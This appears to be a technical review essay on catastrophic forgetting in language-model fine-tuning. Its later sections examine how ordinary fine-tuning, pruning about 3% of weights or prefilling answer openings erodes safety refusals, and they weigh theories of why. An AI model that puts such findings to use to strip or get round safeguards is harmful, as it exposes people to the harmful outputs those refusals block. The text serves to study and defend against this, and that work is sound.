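If KL determines forgetting, then SFT should forget very little when its labels require as little KL as possible. In ParityMNIST, it is easy to work out which labels those are. Suppose that for an image of an 8, the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.19 and each odd label 0.01. The closest fully accurate distribution keeps the even labels in their original proportions and gives each a probability of 0.2. Its reverse KL from the starting network is 0.05 nats. Always answering 0 is just as accurate but has a reverse KL of 1.66 nats. (Forward KL is infinite for both, because both rule out the odd labels completely.)

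SFT on labels drawn from the closest distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the network's final output distribution rather than on the training algorithm. But labels so close to the starting network's own outputs probably also require smaller weight changes, so these tests do not separate function distance from weight distance.

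### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two main ways. It trains on the model's own samples, and it lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. A method that lowered the probability of wrong answers but took all its answers from other models behaved like SFT. The difference between GRPO and SFT therefore came from training on the model's own samples.

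They also prove a theorem for rewards of 1 or 0. Under its assumptions, policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, converges to the policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting policy among all policies that always earn the reward. The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first discards the wrong answers from the model's samples. If p is the model's distribution and S is the set of correct answers, this gives each correct answer y a probability of p(y)/p(S). Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one is closest to p, with a KL of −ln p(S). The second step fits the model to this distribution.

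In the earlier problem, the two correct answers have starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The closest correct distribution keeps their three-to-one ratio and is 0.92 nats from the starting distribution. A distribution that always gives the first answer is 1.20 nats away, and one that always gives the second, as SFT might teach, is 2.30 nats away.

The theorem assumes a finite set of answers and models that form an exponential family. The paper acknowledges that neural networks generally don't meet the second condition. The theorem also assumes that every model in the family gives every answer a nonzero probability, and that at least one model in the family is always right. Taken literally, these last two assumptions conflict unless every answer is correct, so the theorem can only describe a limit that training approaches.

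Each fit must also be exact, or have errors that add up to a finite total. Ordinary gradient steps can violate this condition. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a small step raises the scores of correct answers in proportion to their current probabilities. The score of the answer with probability 0.3 rises three times as fast as that of the answer with probability 0.1, so the ratio between their probabilities grows beyond three to one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* describes the same tendency in training with no penalty. On-policy training therefore favors nearby solutions, but it doesn't always find the nearest one.

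### Sparse updates that came from rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues proposed in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network, while SFT changes nearly all of it. Changing fewer weights might disturb fewer old abilities. However, Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity of updates in their own runs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Near 1/64, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a typical optimizer moves a weight by roughly 0.00001 per step, so a weight near 1/64 rounds back to its old value.

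With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. The weight changes also had full rank under every algorithm, so neither sparsity nor low rank explains why reinforcement learning forgets less.

### On-policy data in other experiments

*Retaining by Doing* independently found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When the 8-billion-weight Llama learned an arithmetic puzzle, SFT gained 25.5 points on the puzzle but lost 36.4 on other tasks, including two safety tests. GRPO gained 60.4 points on the puzzle with no loss on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

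Samples can be somewhat out of date and still limit forgetting. SFT on correct answers from the starting model caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced it to little or none. *TMS* (2026) likewise reports that training without rewards can approximate this benefit by keeping the target answers aligned with the model as it changes.

The evidence for KL as the predictor was weaker. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. The other two methods were SFT on another model's answers and SFT on the starting model's own answers. Of these two, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six combinations. Pooling the tasks probably lowers the correlation,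 because KL was far larger on the arithmetic puzzle than on the other two tasks. One GRPO model reached a KL of 70.6 on the puzzle without forgetting, while an SFT model trained on general knowledge lost 14 points with a KL of 3.0.

### A theory with old and new behavior in one mixture

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyze a model that shows an old behavior with probability b and a new one with probability 1 − b. If the two behaviors never overlap, the loss for SFT on new examples alone contains the term

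ln( 1 / (1 − b) )

At b = 0.75 this is 1.39 nats, and it is zero only when b is zero. SFT therefore eliminates the old behavior even if the model can represent both behaviors perfectly. If a fraction of the training examples show the old behavior, the best b equals that fraction.

Minimizing reverse KL to a target that includes the old behavior preserves that behavior, though training can still distort it, but only to the extent that it overlaps with the new behavior. For bell curves whose centers are δ standard deviations apart, a standard measure of overlap is exp(−δ²/8), which falls from 0.14 at δ = 4 to 0.0003 at δ = 8.

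This comparison gives the two methods different targets, since the reverse-KL target contains the old behavior by assumption and the SFT data does not. A reward for the new task alone would not produce a target that contains the old behavior, but adding a KL penalty toward the starting model can. The theory also has no prompts, so the old and new behaviors compete for the same probability, whereas a language model can change its answers to chemistry questions without changing how it writes code. Forgetting across prompts happens because the prompts share weights, and the mixture does not model that sharing.

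### New knowledge from documents

The relationship between KL and forgetting was less consistent when models learned facts from documents, where there is no reward to train on. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) trained chat models on invented news stories or biomedical texts and measured how KL on the training text correlated with forgetting.

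| Model | Training text | Correlation with loss of instruction following | Correlation with loss of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The news results fit the proposed law moderately well, but three of the four biomedical correlations have the wrong sign. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None does, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the law.

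Their training method is better evidence for staying close to the model's own predictions. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the first part of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training learns to match those predictions without seeing the first part, which forces it to store the information in its weights. With the 7-billion-weight Qwen, this raised accuracy on the news questions from 15.5% to 44.2%, while instruction following fell from 80.7% to 77.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 36.3% under the same limit on forgetting. The method never samples from the model, so forgetting can be reduced without on-policy training.

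Ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to instruction following, mathematics and programming, the skills that post-training had improved most. In three of the four models, gains from post-training and later losses had a correlation of at least 0.83 across skills. KL on the new task gives one number for the whole model, so it can't show which skills will get worse.

### KL on the old task

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger KL on the new task should disrupt old abilities. In the toy network, individual training steps that changed the outputs on digits more also tended to point more toward higher loss on clothing. KL on the new task may therefore indicate how hard training pushes on weights that both tasks share. If so, KL should stop predicting forgetting when something else protects the old task. For example, mixing in old data can reduce forgetting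 without reducing KL on the new task.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL on the new task is a reliable stand-in only when the new and old tasks are similar. They prove a bound that uses forward KL on the old task instead:

change in average reward on old task ≤ B √(H × KL / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and KL is the average KL divergence per token. For accuracy, B is 1. If answers can be 500 tokens long, guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 percentage points requires a KL of no more than 0.00001 nats per token. The median KL Felicio measured for rounding weights to four bits was about 10,000 times as large. Like the Lipschitz bound, this bound shows a quantity that matters but is too strict to be a practical limit.

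They also trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in turn. For the version with 4 billion weights, average accuracy was:

| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT here too, but it still caused a lot. The KL penalty improved this model's final accuracy, though not consistently across model sizes. *Retaining by Doing* had predicted similar forgetting in a simulation, where reinforcement learning began to cause it as the new target moved further from what the model already produced.

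Even KL on old tasks can wrongly predict which of two models forgets more. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on science questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than the SFT version despite a larger forward KL on the old tasks. This doesn't contradict the bound, which only caps the forgetting possible at a given KL, so a model with a larger KL can still forget less. Because the reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

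The same study suggests that models forget less when fine-tuning preserves their internal circuits. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the attention heads in the starting model's circuit, compared with 52% after SFT. But the study identified that circuit using chemistry questions from the new task, so the result provides little evidence about the circuits behind the abilities that the SFT model lost.

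### Weight distance and LoRA

Less forgetting sometimes goes with a smaller weight distance. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, rewrote training answers in the model's own style and added a KL term on the model's own samples. In a model with 3 billion weights, their method gave an average relative L2 distance of 0.0458, compared with 0.0524 for ordinary SFT. Instruction following started at 31.2% and ended at 31.4% with their method and 24.9% with SFT. But this compares only two methods, and theirs also restrains the outputs directly, so the smaller weight distance may be a side effect.

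Luo and colleagues provide stronger evidence that limiting weight changes can help. After each task, their method marks the weights in each matrix that moved furthest, on the theory that these matter most to the task just learned. During later tasks, it penalizes the absolute size of any further change to them. Final accuracy rose from 55.9% with GSPO alone to 67.3% with the penalty. Penalizing the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights clearly mattered. A squared penalty on the marked weights gave 57.4%, but this difference is harder to interpret, because for very small changes a squared penalty with the same coefficient pulls the weights back much more weakly.

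LoRA restricts the form of the weight change instead of its size. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model with LoRA ranks from 8 to 256. The paper measured forgetting by how poorly the tuned model predicted the starting model's next-token choices on encyclopedia text. Forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, with an R² of 0.945 on one dataset and 0.974 on the other, and rank made little difference beyond its effect on that loss. How well a model has learned the new data can't be the whole explanation across training methods, though, since reinforcement learning and SFT cause different amounts of forgetting at equal performance.

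The same paper shows that a benchmark score can hide changes in a model's answers. After one fine-tuning run, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model gave the same answer as the starting model on only 67.2% of the questions.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that LoRA often reduced forgetting but usually learned less. When the 7-billion-weight Qwen learned the news stories, LoRA scored 35.6% on the new facts and 75.9% on instruction following. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate did about as well, scoring 36.3% and 76.7%. In the 3-billion-weight Qwen, however, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning at the same learning rate and lowered the mathematics score only from 37.2% to 36.3%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 23.9%.

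## Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Refusals can fade during fine-tuning just as arithmetic and programming skills do, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on everyday requests paired with helpful answers. Afterwards, both models complied with more harmful requests. (People can also remove a model's safeguards deliberately by fine-tuning it, often at little cost.)

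### One pass over harmless data

The two models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used sets of instructions with answers. LLaVA-Instruct adds images, so the researchers attached an image encoder to Llama for that run. Each run made one pass over the data. The researchers trained all of Llama's weights with the officially recommended settings, which were a learning rate of 0.00002 and 128 examples per step.

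Before and after each fine-tuning run, they gave the model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
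| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. In every run, fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than refusals of other requests.

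Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. More passes over Alpaca did not necessarily do so, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training only on helpful answers may shift the balance from harmlessness toward helpfulness.

### Newer models and noisy measurements

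Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much larger effects from much less data. They trained for five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20, or 25 training steps. They also tested versions of each model given extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The last two columns show accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Starting model | Harmful answers before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples | MMLU before | MMLU after Alpaca |
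|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| with 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| with 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| with 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| with 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

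These results don't show that newer models are more fragile. The learning rate was 2.5 times that of the 2023 Llama runs and the batches were smaller, both of which tend to weaken refusals further. Guo and colleagues also counted every answer the judge rated unsafe, not only those with the worst score.

A perfect refusal rate before fine-tuning poorly predicted the rate afterwards. The versions with 256 extra refusals gave 0% harmful answers before fine-tuning, but afterwards they gave a higher percentage than the unmodified models in all four comparisons.

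Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as mild, which fits Qwen better than Llama. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Since guessing scores 25%, Llama lost almost a third of its margin over chance, while Qwen lost less than a tenth. The Qwen runs are therefore better evidence that refusals are more fragile than other abilities.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council warned that such measurements are unstable. They used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Alpaca and Dolly, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73%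 of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. That gap is almost as large as the effect of Dolly on Llama in the 2023 experiment.

Seed noise of this size can't explain a rise from 6% to 75%, but it could easily reverse a ranking of two datasets or two remedies each tested only once. It is also unclear how many trained refusals these models had before fine-tuning, because the paper calls both of them instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions, which would have had few.

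A response can also count as compliance without being harmful. When asked for insults to use on a relative, one tuned Llama model produced a bland remark about the economy, which the automated judge counted as compliance. Results from closed models are even harder to interpret. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures.

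Their most informative experiment kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written. Training on these did much less damage, and one pass over the Dolly questions even made the model safer. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when they train on their own outputs. It also shows that the damage depends on the data and doesn't come from the mechanics of fine-tuning alone.

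### Refusals that rest on the first few tokens

One explanation for this fragility is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned in pretraining that a refusal usually follows such an opening.

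Safety training can therefore produce a well-behaved model by raising the probability of a few opening words. Researchers tested whether this happens by running the pretrained and safety-trained models over the same harmful answers and computing the KL divergence at each token. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once an answer has begun to comply, the safety-trained model is unlikely to switch to refusing.

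The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after it has started a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and they don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what the model would write after one.

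Ordinary instruction data could easily weaken refusals, because its responses begin with the requested answer. Training on them raises the probability of helpful openings, and since all prompts share the same weights, apologies may become less likely on harmful prompts too. The 2024 paper shows that fine-tuning on harmful data changes the first few tokens most, which is only indirect evidence about ordinary datasets such as Alpaca or Dolly.

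If refusals do fail this way, the failure will barely change the KL averaged over tokens. The paper's example of a refusal is 325 tokens long. If the earlier drop in refusals from 99% to 1% came only from changes to the opening, its KL of 4.5 nats would average 0.014 nats per token over an answer of that length, about an eighth of what Felicio measured for rounding a model's weights to four bits.

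Shallowness seems to result from how developers train refusals. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety training as shallow, a model learns to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The model's divergence from the untrained version is then spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

A model's internal representation of harm, unlike its tendency to refuse, can get stronger as an answer goes on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's internal state at that point. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly this state distinguished it from a harmless one, so a model can evidently represent an answer as harmful while continuing to write it.

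### Three percent of the weights

Refusals may also depend on a small part of the network. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) looked for that part by pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that pruning a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while pruning a random 3% had a negligible effect.

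Three percent of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model is still 210 million weights, and setting a weight to zero is a much larger change than fine-tuning usually makes. The result shows that refusals depend on some weights far more than on others, but it doesn't show that ordinary training changes those weights enough to weaken refusals.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how far a model's weights can move in a random direction before its refusals fail. They picked a random direction, scaled it to the size of each layer's weights, and moved four open chat models along it in small steps. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for typical refusal phrases.

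Near the starting weights, refusals stayed at their original level. Further out, they collapsed almost at once, and they had failed completely by the time each layer had moved by half its own norm. The researchers call the region where refusals held steady a "safety basin" and compare the collapse to a step function. General abilities, by contrast, were best at the starting weights and declined gradually in every direction.

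Part of the sharp edge may come from the measurement. The models always generated the most likely next token. In the two-weight model, this rule produces a refusal whenever the refusal score is above zero, so a smooth decline in the score would look like a sudden loss of refusals. But *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes safety as flat inside the basin and abrupt at its boundary.

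We can estimate how far ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights. Dolly has about 14,600 examples, so one pass in batches of 128 takes 114 steps. The optimizer in the 2023 Llama runs typically moves a weight by no more than the learning rate, 0.00002, at each step. If every step moved a weight in the same direction, it would travel 0.0023, or about 15% of a typical weight of 1/64. If the steps followed a random walk, it would travel about 1.4%. In either case, the model's refusals weakened after the weights had moved a small fraction of the distance at which random movement destroys refusals.

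The direction in which the weights move probably accounts for most of this difference. In the earlier matrix example, a random change had to be 64 times as long as an aligned one to change a given output by the same amount. Peng and colleagues note that the path of fine-tuning is nearly perpendicular to any random direction, so the basin's width along random directions is weak evidence of its width along that path.

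When they plotted fine-tuning runs directly, training on harmful data moved the model out of the basin, while training on a mixture of harmful and safe data kept it inside. They conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it within the basin. This is close to true by definition, since the basin is the region where the model refuses. None of these runs used ordinary data on its own.

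### Springer and colleagues' random-update model

Springer and colleagues start from the same puzzle. If only a few directions in weight space affect refusals, training on an unrelated task should almost always miss them, yet refusals still weaken. The researchers first calculate how little harm a random update would do, then propose why real updates do more.

They measure harm as the average drop in log-probability of the answers a developer considers ideal. If the starting model already gives those answers with the right probabilities, this drop equals the forward KL on the safety prompts. For a small weight change Δ, the KL is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for those prompts.

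Now let Δ be a step of length η in a random direction g, where g has length 1 and n is the number of weights. The squares of g's n components add up to 1. No component is special, so each square averages 1/n. The products of different components average zero, because each is as likely to be positive as negative. Only the diagonal entries of F remain, and

expected harm ≈ η² Tr(F) / 2n

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of those diagonal entries. It is also the sum of the eigenvalues, which measure the model's sensitivity along each of F's main directions.

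If a model has a billion weights, and ten directions in weight space have a sensitivity of 1,000 while the rest have none, the trace is 10,000. A random step of length 0.01 causes an expected harm of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. A step of the same length along one of the ten sensitive directions causes a harm of 0.05 nats, a hundred million times as much.

This fits the flat interior of the safety basin, but the protection depends on sensitive directions being extremely rare. If they made up 3% of the dimensions, as the pruning result might suggest, about 3% of a random step's squared length, or 17% of its length, would lie along them. The expected harm would be only about 33 times less than from a step of the same length entirely within those directions.

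### How curvature could bend the path

Real fine-tuning steps are not random, because they follow the gradient of the task loss. If that gradient points partly along the sensitive directions, refusals start to suffer immediately. Springer and colleagues are more interested in the case where it doesn't. They show how harm could still follow under three conditions:

- **Few sensitive directions:** a small number of eigenvalues of F are large, and the others add up to almost nothing.
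- **An orthogonal start:** at the starting weights, the task gradient is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** as training moves the weights, the task gradient turns toward the sensitive directions.

To see how the path bends, treat training as continuous movement. Let g now stand for the task gradient at the starting weights and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss there. The weights move with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg. After a short time t, the weights have therefore moved by about

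−t g + ½ t² H g

If g is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the first term has no effect on refusals. But Hg can point in a different direction from g, so the second term may lie partly along the sensitive directions. If it does, the drift along them grows as t². Harm grows as the square of the drift, and therefore as t⁴.

A model with two weights illustrates the mechanism. Let the task loss be −u + uv, where refusals depend only on v and both weights start at zero. At first, gradient descent raises u and leaves v unchanged. Once u is positive, lowering v also reduces the loss. Early in training, at time t, u is about t, so v falls at a rate of about t and reaches about −t²/2. If the harm is 50v², doubling the training time from t = 0.1 to t = 0.2 multiplies it by 16, from 0.00125 to 0.02 nats.

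A one-time check would miss this possibility. A developer who compared the gradient with the sensitive directions at the start of training would find no overlap, so removing the overlapping part of that first gradient would change nothing. Springer and colleagues conclude that defenses of this kind have to track the sensitive directions throughout training.

They even call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but it is inevitable only if the conditions hold, and one of them, curvature coupling, is an assumption about the task and the model. In the example, v would never move if the loss had no uv term.

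The published proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. Its lower bound on the harm is a term proportional to t⁴ minus an error that can be as large as a multiple of t³. For small t, this error can exceed the t⁴ term, so the bound can be negative and doesn't establish that there is any harm. The law holds in the two-weight example because I chose a harm with no third-order error.

Springer and colleagues suggest that the t⁴ law explains why refusals often seem to hold for a while and then collapse, but a sudden collapse has simpler explanations. In the first section's two-weight model, the refusal score can fall from 5 to −5 at a constant speed without any bending of the path. The model then still refuses 92% of the time a quarter of the way through, but only 8% of the time three-quarters of the way through.

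### Testing the theory

The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. To check for a small number of sensitive directions, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, and built a Fisher matrix from them. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. But if each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any model, so only the steep decline within those 100 is evidence for the theory.

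They then gave each fine-tuned model an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, using the compressed weight change and the compressed Fisher matrix. Apart from the compression, this is twice the local estimate of KL on the safe answers. They compared it with a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, which another language model assigned to answers to 520 harmful requests:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
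|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

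An earlier study had selected the Alpaca examples as especially damaging to Llama 2. With full fine-tuning, the two sets of bad advice had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the first three datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples did a lot of damage, but their scores weren't clearly higher than those of the harmless data. Springer and colleagues suggest that this happened because the random projection added noise or because Alpaca is too varied.

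The score also fits the math problems poorly. They raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, close to the 3.78 for risky financial advice, yet the paper counts them among the datasets with low overlap. On Qwen, the score seems to separate types of data better than degrees of harm.

For LoRA, overlap and harm had no clear relation. One suggested reason is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, so a Fisher matrix from the starting model no longer describes the sensitive directions. Two of the LLaMA runs with LoRA ended with a harmfulness score of 1.10, just below the starting model's 1.11, which contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

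How well LoRA preserves refusals varies widely between studies. It gave Qwen3 almost no protection here. In Guo and colleagues' runs on Llama 3.1, LoRA held harmful answers to 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples, compared with 75.4% for full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, LoRA's rate reached 44.8%.

Even where the overlap score works, it doesn't test the new part of the theory, because it uses only the finished weight change and can't show whether training curved toward the sensitive directions or moved toward them from the start. A developer also has to fine-tune the model before computing the score, and by then it is easy to test the model's refusals directly. Measuring curvature coupling itself required too much computation.

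The experiments also did not test the t⁴ law, which would require measuring harm repeatedly during a run. As long as the local formula holds, doubling the training time should multiply the harm by 16 if curvature causes it, but by 4 if the gradient points along sensitive directions from the start.

### Are there separate safety directions?

The theory holds only if ordinary training initially avoids some directions that matter for refusals. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none.

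Researchers subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and extracted the main directions of the difference, which earlier work had treated as safety directions. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

The same share of the update's squared length survived for math data, harmful data and random directions. But the surviving part had more effect than an equally long part along random directions. It improved math more after training on math, and it made the model more harmful after training on harmful answers. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect on the model's behavior.

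In another experiment, they trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data and removed the part of the update along the main directions. Both harmfulness and math accuracy fell. Removing the main directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. They also compared the updates from useful, harmful and safety training. If harmful training worked by reversing safety training, the harmful and safety updates should share the most directions. That pair never had the most overlap, and in some comparisons it had the least.

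This doesn't directly refute Springer and colleagues, who define sensitive directions by the Fisher matrix. Those directions could differ from the ones safety training changed. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so safety could still be separable in a more complicated way.

The results of Ponkshe and colleagues make it less plausible that fine-tuning starts out orthogonal to the directions that refusals depend on. If refusals and mathematics depend on the same sensitive directions, a gradient that improves mathematics will probably have a component along them from the first step. Refusals could then weaken even without the effect of curvature. A defense that blocked those directions would also block much of the learning, as happened when Ponkshe and colleagues removed them.

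### The routing account

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts "routing", their term for the last stage, which turns that recognition into a refusal.

They first tested a rival explanation, that a minority of examples in ordinary data have gradients that conflict with safety. They used a published method to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on these still raised harmful answers to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Examples picked by a second method raised them to 66.7%. Conflicting examples make the damage worse, but most of it happens without them. This would be expected if curvature bends the path, though the examples least similar to harmful data aren't necessarily perpendicular to the sensitive directions.

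Guo and colleagues' curvature measurements seem to contradict Springer and colleagues, who argue that safety training leaves a model in a sharply curved region. After extra refusal training, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals fell about a hundredfold in most layers of Guo and colleagues' Llama model. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, but it kept falling in the middle layers. The corresponding eigenvalue for a science quiz, used for comparison, rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer.

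These figures are hard to interpret because they come from the empirical Fisher, with refusals as the labels. In the two-weight model, the empirical Fisher's factor of (1 − p)² shrinks more than 5,000-fold as p, the probability of refusing, rises from 50% to 99.3%, while the true Fisher's factor shrinks only 38-fold. A model will therefore look much flatter once it learns to refuse, and sharper again once it stops. The prompts also came from the dataset used for the extra refusal training, which would exaggerate the flattening. So the sharpening could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. However, this factor alone wouldn't explain why only the last layers became sharper.

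Guo and colleagues also converted the model's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens, then compared words that begin refusals with words that begin compliant answers. The refusal signal remained after fine-tuning, and its score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended up higher.

To test for causation, they copied the internal state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusal and compliance. But only a normalization step and the output matrix come after the last layer, so copying its state transfers nearly everything that determines the next token. The result would be high wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

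The smaller effects of copying earlier layers are more informative, because they suggest that the fine-tuned model's later layers undo the difference. Even these effects may be understated, since the later layers also use the states at the prompt positions, which the experiment did not change.

Refusals were easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In the Llama model trained on 10,000 extra refusals, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's knowledge of what to refuse survived fine-tuning.

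The apology is weak evidence for that, because in Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiment it worked just as well on the pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training to preserve. Recovery from ten examples is stronger evidence, but it needs a comparison with a pretrained model given the same ten examples. If that model learned to refuse just as quickly, fast recovery would show only that refusing is easy to learn.

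## Penalties meant to keep refusals during fine-tuning

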